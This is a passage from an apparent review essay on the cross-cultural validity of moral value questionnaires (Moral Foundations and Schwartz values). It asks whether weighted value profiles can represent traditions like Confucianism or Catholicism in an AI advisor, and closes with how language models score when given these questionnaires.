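Loyalty passed narrowly, with 28 of its 114 baselines deviating, and one more would have exceeded the limit. Purity failed clearly. Its two items about chastity and virginity are by far the best indicators of purity, while the statement that the body is like a temple is more closely associated with authority. A purity score therefore mostly measures views on sexual morality and is a weak guide to how someone regards mourning rites or food rules.

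Even for care, comparing averages can mislead. Japan averaged 3.03 and Egypt 4.38, on a scale from 1 to 5. But the Egyptians scored higher on every foundation, and Japan had the lowest average on five of the six. If we subtract each country's average across the six foundations, as researchers do to centre Schwartz scores, care is +0.30 in Japan and +0.20 in Egypt. Either the Japanese respondents care less about nearly everything moral, or they are more reluctant to say that a statement describes them extremely well. Invariance tests cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they only detect baselines that shift for some statements and not others. If people in one country mark every statement a point lower, the whole shift appears in the model as a difference in values.

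Sheppard and colleagues advise against the original MFQ and recommend the MFQ-2, though with caution about its purity scale. They found only one cross-cultural study of the MFQ-2, by its developers. Other researchers have since confirmed its six factors among 1,099 people in Turkey.

### Five dimensions or two?

A questionnaire with five scales can measure fewer than five distinct things if some of the scales are strongly correlated. Among the 1,282 Norwegians whose averages appeared earlier, Andersen and Dichas report a correlation of 0.61 between care and fairness, and correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 among the three binding foundations. Care and fairness correlate less with the binding foundations, at 0.08 to 0.37.

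These figures understate how closely the foundations are related, because errors in the scores weaken the correlations. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. Reliability is estimated here from how strongly a scale's items correlate with each other. Its maximum is 1, and the Norwegian scales range from 0.62 to 0.72. For care and fairness, the corrected correlation is 0.61 / √(0.62 × 0.64) = 0.97. The table shows the corrected correlations for all ten pairs.

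| Pair of foundations | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Care and fairness | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Loyalty and authority | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Authority and purity | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Loyalty and purity | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Care and loyalty | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Care and purity | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Fairness and loyalty | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Fairness and purity | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Care and authority | 0.18 | 0.28 |
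| Fairness and authority | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The correction may be too large, because this measure tends to underestimate reliability. Even so, a Norwegian's care score contains almost all the information in their fairness score. The Norwegian sample's answers to the original questionnaire look much more two-dimensional than five-dimensional.

However, Atari and colleagues found that the MFQ-2 foundations cluster differently across countries. In the United States, care and equality formed one cluster and the other four foundations formed a second, matching the familiar distinction between individualizing and binding foundations. In 16 of the 19 other countries, all six foundations formed a single cluster. Ireland and New Zealand resembled the United States, while in Peru equality clustered with purity. So the distinction may describe a few mostly English-speaking countries better than it describes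 humanity.

The foundations form a single cluster, but they are not interchangeable. Equality and proportionality correlate at only 0.21 on average across the 19 countries, ranging from roughly zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. Splitting fairness into these two foundations therefore separated concerns that the older score had mixed.

How much this matters depends on how an advisor uses the dimensions. If it uses them as weights, two that correlate at 0.97 are nearly redundant, because hardly anyone will weight them differently. If it uses them as headings to organize reasons, the correlation is not a problem. People who care a great deal about suffering also tend to care about fairness, but the father's two falls are a reason about suffering, and the brother's doing all the driving is a separate reason about fairness. A designer could therefore keep both headings while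 admitting that the questionnaire does not show which matters more to the woman.

### Schwartz's circle and country averages

Schwartz's values have had larger tests, with more consistent results. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) analysed answers to the 57-portrait questionnaire from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, in 32 language versions. When they pooled the groups with equal weight, the 19 values fell around the circle in exactly the predicted order. Forty of the 49 groups had arrangements that matched the pooled one well, and only Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not.

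Configural and metric invariance held for three of the four large groups of values, but not for self-enhancement. In 27 of the 49 cultural groups, people's answers did not separate achievement, control over others and wealth as the model required. The model fitted worse in less developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people have less use for fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest where life is insecure. Humility, one of the values added in the nineteen-value version, was measured reliably in only four groups.

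Scalar invariance, which requires equal baselines across cultures, failed for all four groups of values. By the usual rule, an index of fit may drop by no more than 0.01 when this requirement is added. The index dropped from 0.947 to 0.877 for self-transcendence, and by about as much or more for the others. Schwartz and Cieciuch conclude that their data can't be used to compare averages across cultures, and they decline to publish norms for each country.

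The circle still holds despite this failure because it depends on which values rise and fall together among the people in a group. Suppose everyone in one country marks each tradition portrait a point higher out of politeness. Tradition still correlates with the other values as before, so it keeps its place on the circle. But the country's average for tradition rises by a point, and a researcher would mistake the country for an unusually traditional one.

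An advisor can therefore use the circle with some confidence to work out which of a person's values are likely to conflict. Country averages are a weaker basis for advice. Yao and colleagues compare models with countries and suggest training a model towards a country's average, but these averages may partly reflect how people tend to answer questionnaires. Witte et al. (2020) also object on theoretical grounds that averaging individuals' scores discards the theory's two-dimensional structure. For example, if half a country puts self-direction first and security last, and the other half does the reverse, the country's average doesn't describe anyone in it.

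Comparisons between a few countries can be sounder. The 21-portrait version reached partial scalar invariance for three of the four large groups of values in China, Germany and Russia, and Sheppard and colleagues recommend it partly for that reason. The evidence for the ten separate values is weaker. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that earlier tests with European data could distinguish only seven of them, and that even these lacked scalar invariance.

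Nationality may not matter much. Sheppard and colleagues cite an estimate from 19 countries that it accounts for only about 4 per cent of the differences in people's self-rated values, which they take as a sign that the values are consistent across cultures. The figure has the same baseline problem as the averages, but if it is roughly right, a designer who guesses the woman's values from her nationality will usually guess badly.

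The circle's overall structure can also hold while individual values change position. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the 57-portrait version to 9,590 people in China aged 11 to 60, more than half of them under 18. The two main oppositions appeared as predicted. But dependability, which Schwartz places beside caring within benevolence, lay between self-enhancement and conservation. Wang and colleagues explain that in China a person needs a reputation for integrity to succeed, and that being reliable also means doing what one's role requires. Security lay close to universalism, perhaps because respondents thought of their own safety as part of everyone's.

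Such shifts would affect advice. Suppose the woman has promised her brother that she will take over the driving. An advisor using Schwartz's scheme would count keeping the promise as benevolence, whereas many of these Chinese respondents might connect it with good standing and duty. Wang and colleagues also found scalar invariance between men and women but not between age groups, so even within one country researchers cannot safely compare teenagers' average scores with their parents'.

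### Rival lists

Even if invariance were perfect, meaning that people everywhere understood the questions in the same way, the questions might not cover the right subjects. According to two rival theories, the questions about the moral foundations fail to cover them.

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues developed Morality as Cooperation, the theory that moral rules are solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation. Using game theory and evolutionary biology, they predicted that people would regard seven kinds of conduct as good: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting what others already possess. In 2019, they searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgements of these seven. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from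 Chuuk in Micronesia, where openly stealing from others could earn admiration as a show of dominance.

On this view, Moral Foundations Theory has no clear place for family, reciprocity, bravery or property, because its founders collected likely candidates without a theory to guide the search. The woman's case supports the complaint about family. The original MFQ puts its family item under loyalty, along with country, but many people would do things for a parent that they would never do for a nation. The ethnographic evidence shows that the seven kinds of conduct are widely admired, but not that the list is complete, because the researchers searched only for those seven.

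Defenders of moral foundations can reply that Curry's list has a gap too, since it doesn't include purity as a separate concern, although the Brahmins plainly regard their mourning rules as moral. The defenders can also add foundations from Curry's list, because they never fixed the number.

Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein make a more radical objection. They argue that people judge an act wrong when they see someone intentionally hurting someone vulnerable, and that the supposed foundations are varieties of perceived harm. Cultures then differ mainly in what they think causes harm and who can suffer it. The Brahmins fit this account surprisingly well, because some of those Shweder interviewed believed that a son who broke the mourning rules endangered his father's soul. If Gray and Schein are right, an advisor should ask the user whom she thinks each option would hurt, and a separate passage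 on purity could misrepresent what worries her.

The standard reply is that people who condemned the brother and sister in Haidt's story without finding a reason seem to have mentioned harms only to justify a judgement they had already made. Gray and Schein answer that people pressed for time are more likely to see victims in supposedly harmless wrongs, so people seem to perceive harm early. People who think morality has several foundations can still object that a notion of harm broad enough to include souls, families and the social order no longer explains much. The psychometric evidence does not decide the matter. The single cluster found in most countries fits a theory with one underlying concern, but the near-zero correlation between equality and proportionality in Belgium shows that people can differ widely about what counts as a wrong.

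Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) combined the lists in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*. They wrote 140 statements to cover Schwartz's 19 values and labelled them with moral foundations and kinds of cooperation. They then asked 35 people living in 22 countries to sort the statements by priority, with a fixed number allowed at each level. The sorts reflected three broad outlooks, which the researchers call empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. The sample is too small to show how common each outlook is, but the result suggests that people who have to choose between values combine them in recognizable patterns.

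### Concerns that the lists leave out

Filial piety is the best-documented gap and the one that matters most to the woman. Wang and colleagues name it among the core values of Confucianism, but it has no score of its own among Schwartz's 19 values. Tradition ranked only sixteenth among their respondents. A designer would be wrong to infer from that rank that these people care little about what they owe their parents, because Schwartz defines tradition as maintaining cultural, family or religious customs.

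Psychologists have built separate questionnaires for filial piety, and Sheppard and colleagues found 13 articles that used them. The structure of one questionnaire held up in Australia, Singapore and Poland. Another, about what people do for their parents, reached partial scalar invariance across the United States, Italy and Malaysia. This limited evidence suggests that filial duty is a measurable concern well beyond China.

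Honour is another example. After finding that the original MFQ worked badly in Iran, Mohammad Atari and two colleagues interviewed Iranians about their values. They proposed an additional foundation there, *qeirat*, which involves protecting female relatives, one's partner, the wider family and the country. Loyalty covers part of this, but not the special duty towards women, which many people inside and outside Iran would criticize. An advisor that left *qeirat* out would miss what some users feel most strongly, but including it would again raise the problem of users with bad values.

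According to Ubuntu, a body of southern African moral thought, a person becomes a person through other people. Relationships are then part of being a person, and fit awkwardly as one value among ten. The survey evidence is indirect because it concerns personality. Sheppard and colleagues report that Black South Africans were more likely than White South Africans to describe people by what they do for others, such as taking care of sick friends, and less likely to describe them by general traits. Researchers who built a personality inventory from South Africa's 11 official languages found two factors for how people treat others, where the standard Western model has only agreeableness. The same two factors later appeared in Dutch samples, so a list that starts from African languages can also describe Europeans.

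Defenders of the established lists can reply that Haidt and Joseph never meant the foundations to catalogue everything people value. To count as a foundation, a concern must be widespread and show signs of an innate basis, among other criteria. On their account, a culture builds filial piety from authority, loyalty and care. Schwartz's theory can also add new concerns by dividing its circle of values more finely. The nineteen-value version, for example, added face, the wish to protect one's public image and avoid humiliation. Defenders and critics agree that some past failures came from the questionnaires rather than the theories, and the better results of the MFQ-2 support this.

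The analogy with cooking is plausible, but a designer can't identify the dish from the ingredients alone. Researchers could test whether a filial piety score helps predict how people treat their parents once the foundation scores are taken into account. If it does, an advisor needs the extra score. Unlike the MFQ-2, the most widely used filial piety scale separates care that comes from gratitude and affection from obedience that parents can demand because they are parents. The woman may care for her father out of strong gratitude and affection but feel little duty to obey him. Because the MFQ-2's authority score includes an item on obeying one's parents, it could make her seem to have only a weak sense of what she owes him.

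## What is lost when a tradition becomes a set of weights

A separate score for filial piety would fill one gap in the lists, but adding scores would not show whether they can stand in for Confucianism itself. A designer could test this by recording how much weight Confucianism gives each value dimension, then asking a reader who has never heard of the tradition to work out from the numbers what a Confucian would advise. If the reader's answers are right, an advisor needs only the numbers; otherwise, the mistakes point to what the numbers leave out.

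The question matters because researchers have mostly worked with value dimensions rather than named traditions. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology, nine of them about systems that give ethical advice. Of the 92, 49 built on Moral Foundations Theory and six used Schwartz's values. Only 26 mentioned an ethical theory such as utilitarianism, and 16 discussed one in any detail. One paper called Moral Foundations Theory an ethical framework, although it is purely descriptive.

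### One profile, two traditions

Suppose a Confucian and a Catholic each describe what grown children owe a parent, and both accounts get weights of 0.4 for tradition, 0.4 for benevolence and very little for anything else. Both would probably tell the woman that she must make sure somebody looks after her father properly, but for different reasons. The Confucian starts from what she received from her parents, beginning with her own body, and regards the family as the place where people learn to treat anyone well. The Catholic starts from the commandment to honour one's father and mother. The Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, adds that adult children no longer have to obey their parents but still owe them respect and, as far as they can, help in old age.

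Now suppose her father beat her when she was young. Confucians tell a story about Zengzi, a disciple of Confucius, who let his father beat him unconscious for damaging some melon plants. Confucius was angry with him. He said that the sage-king Shun had put up with his father's light stick but run from the heavy one, and that Zengzi, by staying, had risked making his father a murderer. On this reasoning, a child may flee for the father's sake. A Catholic priest would more likely begin with the daughter's safety and dignity, and might tell her that she can forgive her father without living with him.

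Now that he is eighty-one and too frail to physically hurt anybody, only one of the two reasons still applies. He is no longer in danger of becoming a murderer, but living with him could still seriously harm her. A Confucian might find other grounds for her to keep away. But a reader with only the shared profile could not tell which reason belonged to which tradition, or even that there were two reasons.

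A defender of weights could separate many traditions by adding dimensions such as forgiveness and filial piety. But a score only records how much someone cares about a duty, and the story of the two sticks is about when a duty lapses. Two Confucians with identical scores for filial piety could disagree about the heavy stick.

### Prohibitions that nothing can outweigh

Some traditions forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. Kant held that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where one's friend is hiding, and the Catholic Church forbids the deliberate killing of an innocent person. In a weighted sum every value has a finite weight, so it seems strong enough opposing reasons must override any prohibition.

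In fact this depends on the scale. Take the scheme from the woman's example, with ratings in whole steps from −2 to +2 and weights that add up to 1. Add a row for the prohibition, with a weight of *w*. An act that breaks the prohibition gets −1 in this row and every other act gets 0. Now make the case for breaking it as strong as the scale allows, so that the forbidden option has +2 on all the other values and the permitted option has −2 on all of them:

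forbidden option = 2 − *w*

permitted option = −2

The other values can never favour the forbidden option by more than these 4 points. If *w* is 3, the forbidden option scores −1 and the permitted option −2, so the forbidden option wins. If *w* is 4, the two tie. If *w* is above 4, the permitted option wins here and in every milder case, so a weighted sum can represent an absolute prohibition.

The row needs its own two ratings. If the designer gave honesty a weight of 5 and rated it on the full scale, an option with +2 for honesty would beat an option with +1 whatever else was at stake, and the scoring would never favor keeping quiet out of kindness.

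The solution also fails once ratings have no upper limit. With a cap of +2, saving one life and saving a thousand may get the same rating, so a designer might reasonably want to remove the cap. Suppose benevolence has a weight of 0.4 and its rating rises by one for each life saved. Benevolence then outweighs a prohibition with a weight of 5 at thirteen lives, because 0.4 × 13 = 5.2, and a heavier prohibition only raises the number of lives required. Fractional ratings cause a similar problem, because if a one-in-ten risk of killing someone is rated −0.1, the penalty falls from 5 to 0.5, and ordinary advantages can outweigh it.

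Most prohibitions also have conditions. The Church forbids assisted death for the father dying of cancer in the FaithfulBench case. But it lets his family refuse burdensome treatment, and it lets his doctors give painkillers that may shorten his life, provided nobody intends his death. All three courses could hasten his death, so someone has to decide which of them gets the −1, and the size of the weight doesn't help with that decision. The filters that Giubilini and Savulescu propose would be simpler, since they would remove forbidden options before the adding starts, but whoever writes a filter would still have to get the same conditions from the tradition.

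### Considerations that change one another

Adding up considerations also assumes that each one counts for the same amount whatever else is present. Kagan argued in *The additive fallacy* (1988) that moral philosophers often make this assumption without noticing. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, illustrates the problem with an argument by James Rachels. A man sets out to drown his cousin. In one version he does so, and in the other he finds the cousin already drowning and stands by. The two versions seem equally bad, so Rachels concludes that the distinction between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally in euthanasia either. His conclusion follows only if the distinction must count equally everywhere, but it might matter a great deal in a hospital even if it doesn't matter in the drowning cases.

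Brown also discusses a view of Kant's that no fixed weight for happiness can reproduce. Kant thought it better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. A positive weight makes the sum higher when the vicious person is happy, and a negative weight makes it higher when the virtuous person is unhappy.

Keeling proves the general point in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*. One of his examples, adapted from John Horty, is about someone deciding whether to go for a run. Heat alone is a reason not to, and so is rain alone, but the two together are pleasant enough. Let *h* be the weight of heat and *r* the weight of rain. Each weight is added if its condition is present and subtracted if it is absent, and the advice is to run if the total is zero or more.

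| Weather | Should one run? | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Hot and raining | Yes | *h* + *r* ≥ 0 |
| Hot and dry | No | *h* − *r* < 0 |
| Cool and raining | No | −*h* + *r* < 0 |
| Cool and dry | Yes | −*h* − *r* ≥ 0 |

Adding the two middle rows gives 0 < 0, which is impossible, so no weights produce this advice.

People who think reasons do add up can answer that the basic reason here is comfort, not heat or rain, and that comfort always counts in favour of running. Schwarz's *Is value additive?* defends adding in a similar way, beginning with things that people want for their own sake, such as freedom from pain. Keeling accepts that the reply works for examples like the run but raises a further objection. Sometimes either of two reasons is enough by itself, as when the woman should go home if her father is either ill or lonely. In other cases only both together are enough.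 When one reason is present and the other absent, the sum is either *a* − *b* or *b* − *a*. These can give the same verdict only if both are zero, and a fixed rule has to treat zero always as a yes or always as a no. The model can therefore handle one kind of case but not the other. A designer could set a different passing mark for each question, although Keeling argues that no plausible repair succeeds.

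Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that a consideration must even keep counting on the same side, a view he calls holism about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a remark whose humour may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a handout from a Harvard philosophy seminar, collects Dancy's own examples. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from the library. A promise is normally a reason to do what one promised, but not if one was forced to make it. Other facts strengthen or weaken a reason without cancelling it. The woman's reason to go home is weaker because her brother lives ten minutes away, and would be much stronger if he emigrated.

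Dancy's opponents reply that he describes the reasons incompletely. The full reason for returning the book is that one borrowed it from its rightful owner, and that always counts in favor of returning it. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, adds that some considerations, such as the fact that an action makes an animal suffer, are hard to imagine changing from one case to another. Dancy expects the full description to keep growing until it includes nearly everything about the situation, which would make it useless as a guide. According to the seminar handout, this is doubtful because it is hard to think of more than three or four conditions for any of his examples. If that is right, people can write the conditions down, as legal and religious traditions have done for centuries, for example in Maimonides's ruling on a parent who has lost their mind.

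The advisor could also keep its weights fixed and let the ratings vary with the situation. Keeping a freely made promise might get +2 for conformity, and keeping a forced one 0. This accommodates all of Dancy's examples, but it would also accommodate any other verdicts, including absurd ones. Brown's defence of adding has a similar result. He shows that if a case is divided into parts that don't overlap, adding places almost no limit on how good or bad the whole case can be, and even Kant's view becomes consistent with it. But the parts are then facts such as "she is either virtuous or happy", rather than simple facts such as a person's happiness. There are also as many basic parts as complete cases (2¹⁰ = 1,024 of each for ten yes-or-no features), so nobody could find the values of the parts without having in effect judged every case already.

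The moral judgement then lies in the ratings, which the dimensions do not supply, as the disagreement over paying a carer showed. A designer could get the ratings from a Confucian scholar, or from a language model asked to rate the options as a Confucian would. The resulting advice might well be faithful to Confucianism, but the scholar or model would have done the Confucian reasoning when choosing the ratings, and the weights would only be used to combine them.

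### Whether the words survive translation

Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "thick concept" in 1985 for ideas such as courage, brutality and treachery, which both describe and evaluate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Williams held that these concepts guide action because they usually indicate a reason to do or avoid something. Facts also guide their use, since whether an act was brutal depends on what happened. "Good" and "wrong" are thin by comparison because they evaluate without describing much.

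John McDowell used such concepts to argue that nobody can separate the description from the evaluation. He imagined an outsider trying to learn the word "chaste" without understanding the sexual morality behind it. The outsider could memorize which acts people had called chaste but could not predict which new acts they would call chaste. The reader in the reconstruction test has even less information than the outsider, because the reader gets a score for purity but no list of acts.

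Filial piety shows what can be lost. Parts of it fall under Schwartz's values of conformity, tradition and benevolence. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz explains that people act from benevolence because they have made a concern for others their own, whereas conformity leads them to cooperate to avoid bad consequences for themselves. In the *Analects*, Confucius complains that people think it enough to feed their parents, although they also feed their dogs and horses. He wanted reverence, which someone can lack while still feeding their parents and staying out of trouble with them. A designer who divided filial piety among Schwartz's three values would include the care, obedience and ceremonies but leave out the attitude that Confucius thought made them filial.

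Agape, the Christian love taught in the New Testament, does not match any of Schwartz's values well either. Benevolence is the closest in name, but in his theory it covers only people one is in regular contact with, and the Samaritan in the parable helped a stranger. Universalism extends to strangers, but it combines their welfare with tolerance and the protection of nature, and none of these quite amounts to loving an enemy.

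Schwartz has evidence that his ten basic values are comprehensive. Researchers in 18 countries added items for local values they thought he might have missed, and each correlated with the basic values as he expected, so no new basic value emerged. These correlations show where a local value sits on his circle of values, but someone who knows that filial piety sits near conformity still has to learn what filial piety requires.

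Many philosophers reject McDowell's argument. R. M. Hare thought that one could always, at least in principle, describe what a thick word picks out in neutral terms, without the approval or disapproval. Even if McDowell is right about single words, a few paragraphs and some stories can teach an outsider a lot, so the problem may be one-word labels rather than translation itself. Neutral words are also useful because some people refuse to call anything chaste or blasphemous, rejecting the morality built into those words. A daughter who has left her father's religion could read a passage headed "purity" and learn why he minds who washes him, without agreeing that anyone is unclean.

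### Arguments and corrections

MacIntyre's view that a tradition is a long argument suggests a further loss, in how traditions change. In 2018 Pope Francis revised the Catechism, which had allowed the death penalty in very rare cases, to reject it altogether. The reasons given in the revision include that people keep their dignity even after very serious crimes and that modern prisons can protect the public without executions.

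A weighted scheme can represent the change in Catholic teaching on the death penalty in two ways. The designer can give more weight to universalism, or can keep the weights and lower the rating of executions for security, since they no longer make anyone safer. Both produce the new verdict, but in a country whose prisons cannot hold dangerous men, the first still rules out the death penalty and the second might not. Catholics can settle which reading is right by studying the text and arguing about it, and some have argued that the revision contradicts earlier teaching. A reader who received only the old and new weights could not take part in that argument or judge whether the change was an improvement.

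People can still argue about weights. If an AI advisor told a user that her career had risen in priority, she could decide that this was a mistake. But she would need a reason, and her profile contains none. The advisor could also store the arguments for the weights and a record of past revisions, but it would then be storing much of a tradition.

### How far religions differ on the scales

Traditions might still have distinctive value profiles, even if nobody could rebuild a tradition's advice from its profile. Most of the evidence concerns Western religions and Schwartz's values. Schwartz and Huismans (1995), in *Value Priorities and Religiosity in Four Western Religions*, studied 1,731 people: Jews in Israel, Protestants in the Netherlands, Catholics in Spain and Greek Orthodox Christians in Greece. Participants rated how important each value was as a guiding principle in their lives,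 and the researchers correlated these ratings with how religious the participants were. They then compared 849 Protestants with 827 Catholics in Germany and found that the pattern of correlations there held for both churches, and for groups of different age, gender, education and income.

*Values and religiosity* (Saroglou, Delpierre and Dernelle, 2004) combined these results with later ones, covering 8,551 people in 21 samples from 15 countries. A positive number in the table means that people who were more religious gave the value more importance relative to their other values.

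| Value | Jews | Catholics | Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Conformity | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Benevolence | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Security | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Power | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Achievement | −0.15 | −0.14 | −0.17 |
| Universalism | −0.18 | −0.06 | −0.40 |
| Stimulation | −0.24 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Self-direction | −0.27 | −0.26 | −0.32 |
| Hedonism | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.26 |

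The columns are very similar. Of the 45 pairs that the ten values form, the Jewish and Catholic columns order only two differently. The Muslim and Catholic columns differ on eight, five of which involve universalism. That difference may have little to do with Islam, because the Muslim column is based on 255 people, 183 of them teachers in Turkey. The high figures for tradition are partly circular, because Schwartz's survey includes being devout among its tradition items. When researchers excluded that item in three samples, the correlation was between 0.22 and 0.25.

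These correlations compare more and less religious people within each group, so they don't show what values each religion's members hold on average. Suppose devout Catholics rate tradition at 4 and lax ones at 3, while devout Muslims rate it at 6 and lax ones at 5. The correlations could be identical even though the averages are far apart. Something like this seems to happen among European Christians. Saroglou and colleagues report that religiosity relates to values in the same way for Protestants and Catholics who live in the same country. But Vishkin, Cohen and Kitayama's *Value Endorsement Among Protestants and Catholics Within and Between Countries in Europe* used survey data on 163,586 people in 20 countries and found that Protestants endorse self-transcendence values more than Catholics in the same country do, even after accounting for religiosity and socioeconomic status. With so many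 respondents, even a very small difference would be detectable.

Surveys of believers also measure what believers value, which may differ from what their religion teaches. More religious people gave benevolence more importance but universalism slightly less, and Saroglou and colleagues suggest that their concern for others may stop at their own group. An advisor that took its Christian weights from a survey of Christians would build in this failing, which the parable of the Samaritan was meant to correct. *Consequences of a Multidimensional Approach to Religion* (2005) instead used theological and psychological analysis to identify the goals of Roman Catholicism, then translated them into Schwartz's ten values. That is a better way to profile a tradition, though theologians would have to agree on the translation.

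The link between religiosity and values also varies by country. In Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, the average correlation between religiosity and universalism was −0.06. In Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain it was −0.27, and religious people there also favoured conformity more strongly and hedonism less. A designer who wanted the Catholic profile would have to choose between a Belgian and a Spanish version.

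None of these studies includes enough Confucians, Hindus or Buddhists to compare. Studies of countries cover more of the world, though a country is only a rough substitute for a tradition. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three datasets, the largest with 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that the way people answer questionnaires did not explain the result. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), which draws on findings from 82 countries, also reports that most societies rank values in a similar order, although individuals differ widely.

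A group average can be a poor guide to the values of the group's members. By one estimate, nationality accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in people's values, so the standard deviation of country averages is only 0.2 (the square root of 0.04) times that of individual scores. If a country is one standard deviation above the typical country on some value, its average is only 0.2 standard deviations of individual scores above the international average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 42 per cent of that country's people still fall below the international average.

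Fischer and Schwartz found one exception, conformity, whose pattern suggested a shared culture. Schwartz counts deference to parents as conformity, so the woman's question may fall in the area where groups differ most.

These similarities lend some support to value dimensions. If the same scale works for Jews, Catholics and Muslims, an advisor can use one set of headings for all of them, and users of different faiths can compare their answers. The small differences between groups also suggest that an advisor should ask a user about her priorities rather than infer them from her religion.

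Supporters of whole traditions think the same similarities show how much the scales leave out. Religious Jews and religious Catholics differ from their less religious neighbours in almost the same way. Yet Jewish law provides for divorce and remarriage, while the Catholic Church does not permit someone with a valid marriage to remarry while the other spouse is alive, and the two columns don't show that difference. Religions also consist of more than values. In *Believing, Bonding, Behaving, and Belonging*, Saroglou names four dimensions of religion. A value profile mostly concerns behaving, so it would be odd to expect it to distinguish a Muslim from a Jew.

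### What the weights add

Both readings of the evidence can be right, because a profile may help to compare the people in a tradition even if it is useless for rebuilding the tradition itself. Suppose the woman is Catholic and her brother has married into a Jewish family and converted. Each may assume that the other's religion explains their quarrel about their father. If both score high on benevolence and tradition, they can see that they want much the same thing for him and turn to what divides them, such as whether a paid carer is good enough.

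Profiles also show how much members of one tradition differ. In most countries, more religious people valued security slightly more than others did. In the Czech Republic in 1993, more religious people valued it less, with a correlation of −0.31. Saroglou and colleagues connect this with the decades when the communist state opposed the Church and being religious meant giving up some safety and social standing. An advisor that knew only that a user from Prague was Catholic would have no reason to expect this, but it could learn it from her answers.

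## What value questionnaires show about language models

An advisor built on a language model may favor some values over others even before a user states her own. To identify these priorities, researchers have given models the questionnaires that psychologists give to people, such as the MFQ and the PVQ. People usually answer a questionnaire once, as themselves, whereas a model can answer it hundreds of times, not always in the same way, and can be prompted to answer as a conservative or as the average Egyptian. A model's scores therefore depend a good deal on how the researcher obtained them.

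### How a model fills in a questionnaire

Haslett and colleagues used a fairly typical procedure. They sent the model one MFQ-2 statement at a time with the five possible answers, told it to reply only with a number, repeated this 20 times and averaged the replies. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) instead gave the model all 57 portraits of the longer PVQ at once, to see whether its answers within one session were consistent with one another.

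Researchers repeat the questions because models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much, but even at zero the replies can differ. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite a test in which a large model gave 80 different replies to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero. Some models also reveal how probable each reply was. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used the probabilities of the three likeliest ratings:

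score = sum of (rating × probability of that rating)

If a model gives a probability of 0.7 to a rating of 3, 0.2 to a rating of 2 and 0.1 to a rating of 4, its score is 2.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.9. For models whose probabilities are hidden, Kirgis averaged the ratings from ten replies.

The questions need some adapting, since it is unclear what it would mean for a chatbot to resemble someone who likes expensive things. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues asked models to rate how well each portrait matched the personality their creators wanted them to have, so the answers may partly reflect what a model has learned about its developer's aims. Haslett and colleagues also had to leave five of the 20 models they tested out of one comparison, because those models would not answer certain items, such as whether abortion is justifiable, in any of 20 attempts.

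The order and labels of the answer options can also affect a model's answers. Didenko and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 picked the option in one particular position up to 92 per cent of the time. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements could change when the options were called (A) and (B) instead of Case 1 and Case 2, and concluded that some earlier findings were untenable. The usual remedy is to ask each question again with the options in a different order and average the results.

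Another problem, with no easy remedy, is that models may already know the questionnaires. *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* assumes that models saw its published questionnaires during training, and they probably saw the MFQ and PVQ too. A model may know that a statement about chastity counts towards the purity score, and may even know how American liberals usually answer it.

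### The lean towards care, universalism and self-direction

The first systems tested are now obsolete. In 2022, Fraser and colleagues gave morality questionnaires to Delphi, the system that gave moral verdicts, and found that its answers tended to reflect the outlook of the kinds of people who had labelled its training data. Abdulhai and colleagues tested general language models in 2023. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, by Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, cites their work for two findings that later studies often repeat: models score high on care and fairness, and a prompt can change their scores. In August 2023, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues gave the PVQ to Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ten times each. All four scored higher on universalism and self-direction, and lower on achievement, power and security, than the people in Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 cultural groups.

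Kirgis tested 21 models from six companies on 116 vignettes, each describing someone who violates one moral foundation or breaks a social convention. In a loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. In an authority vignette, a girl defies her father by taking the car after her curfew. The models rated how wrong each act was on a scale from 0 to 4. From each model's rating, Kirgis subtracted the average rating that a national sample of Americans had given the same vignette.

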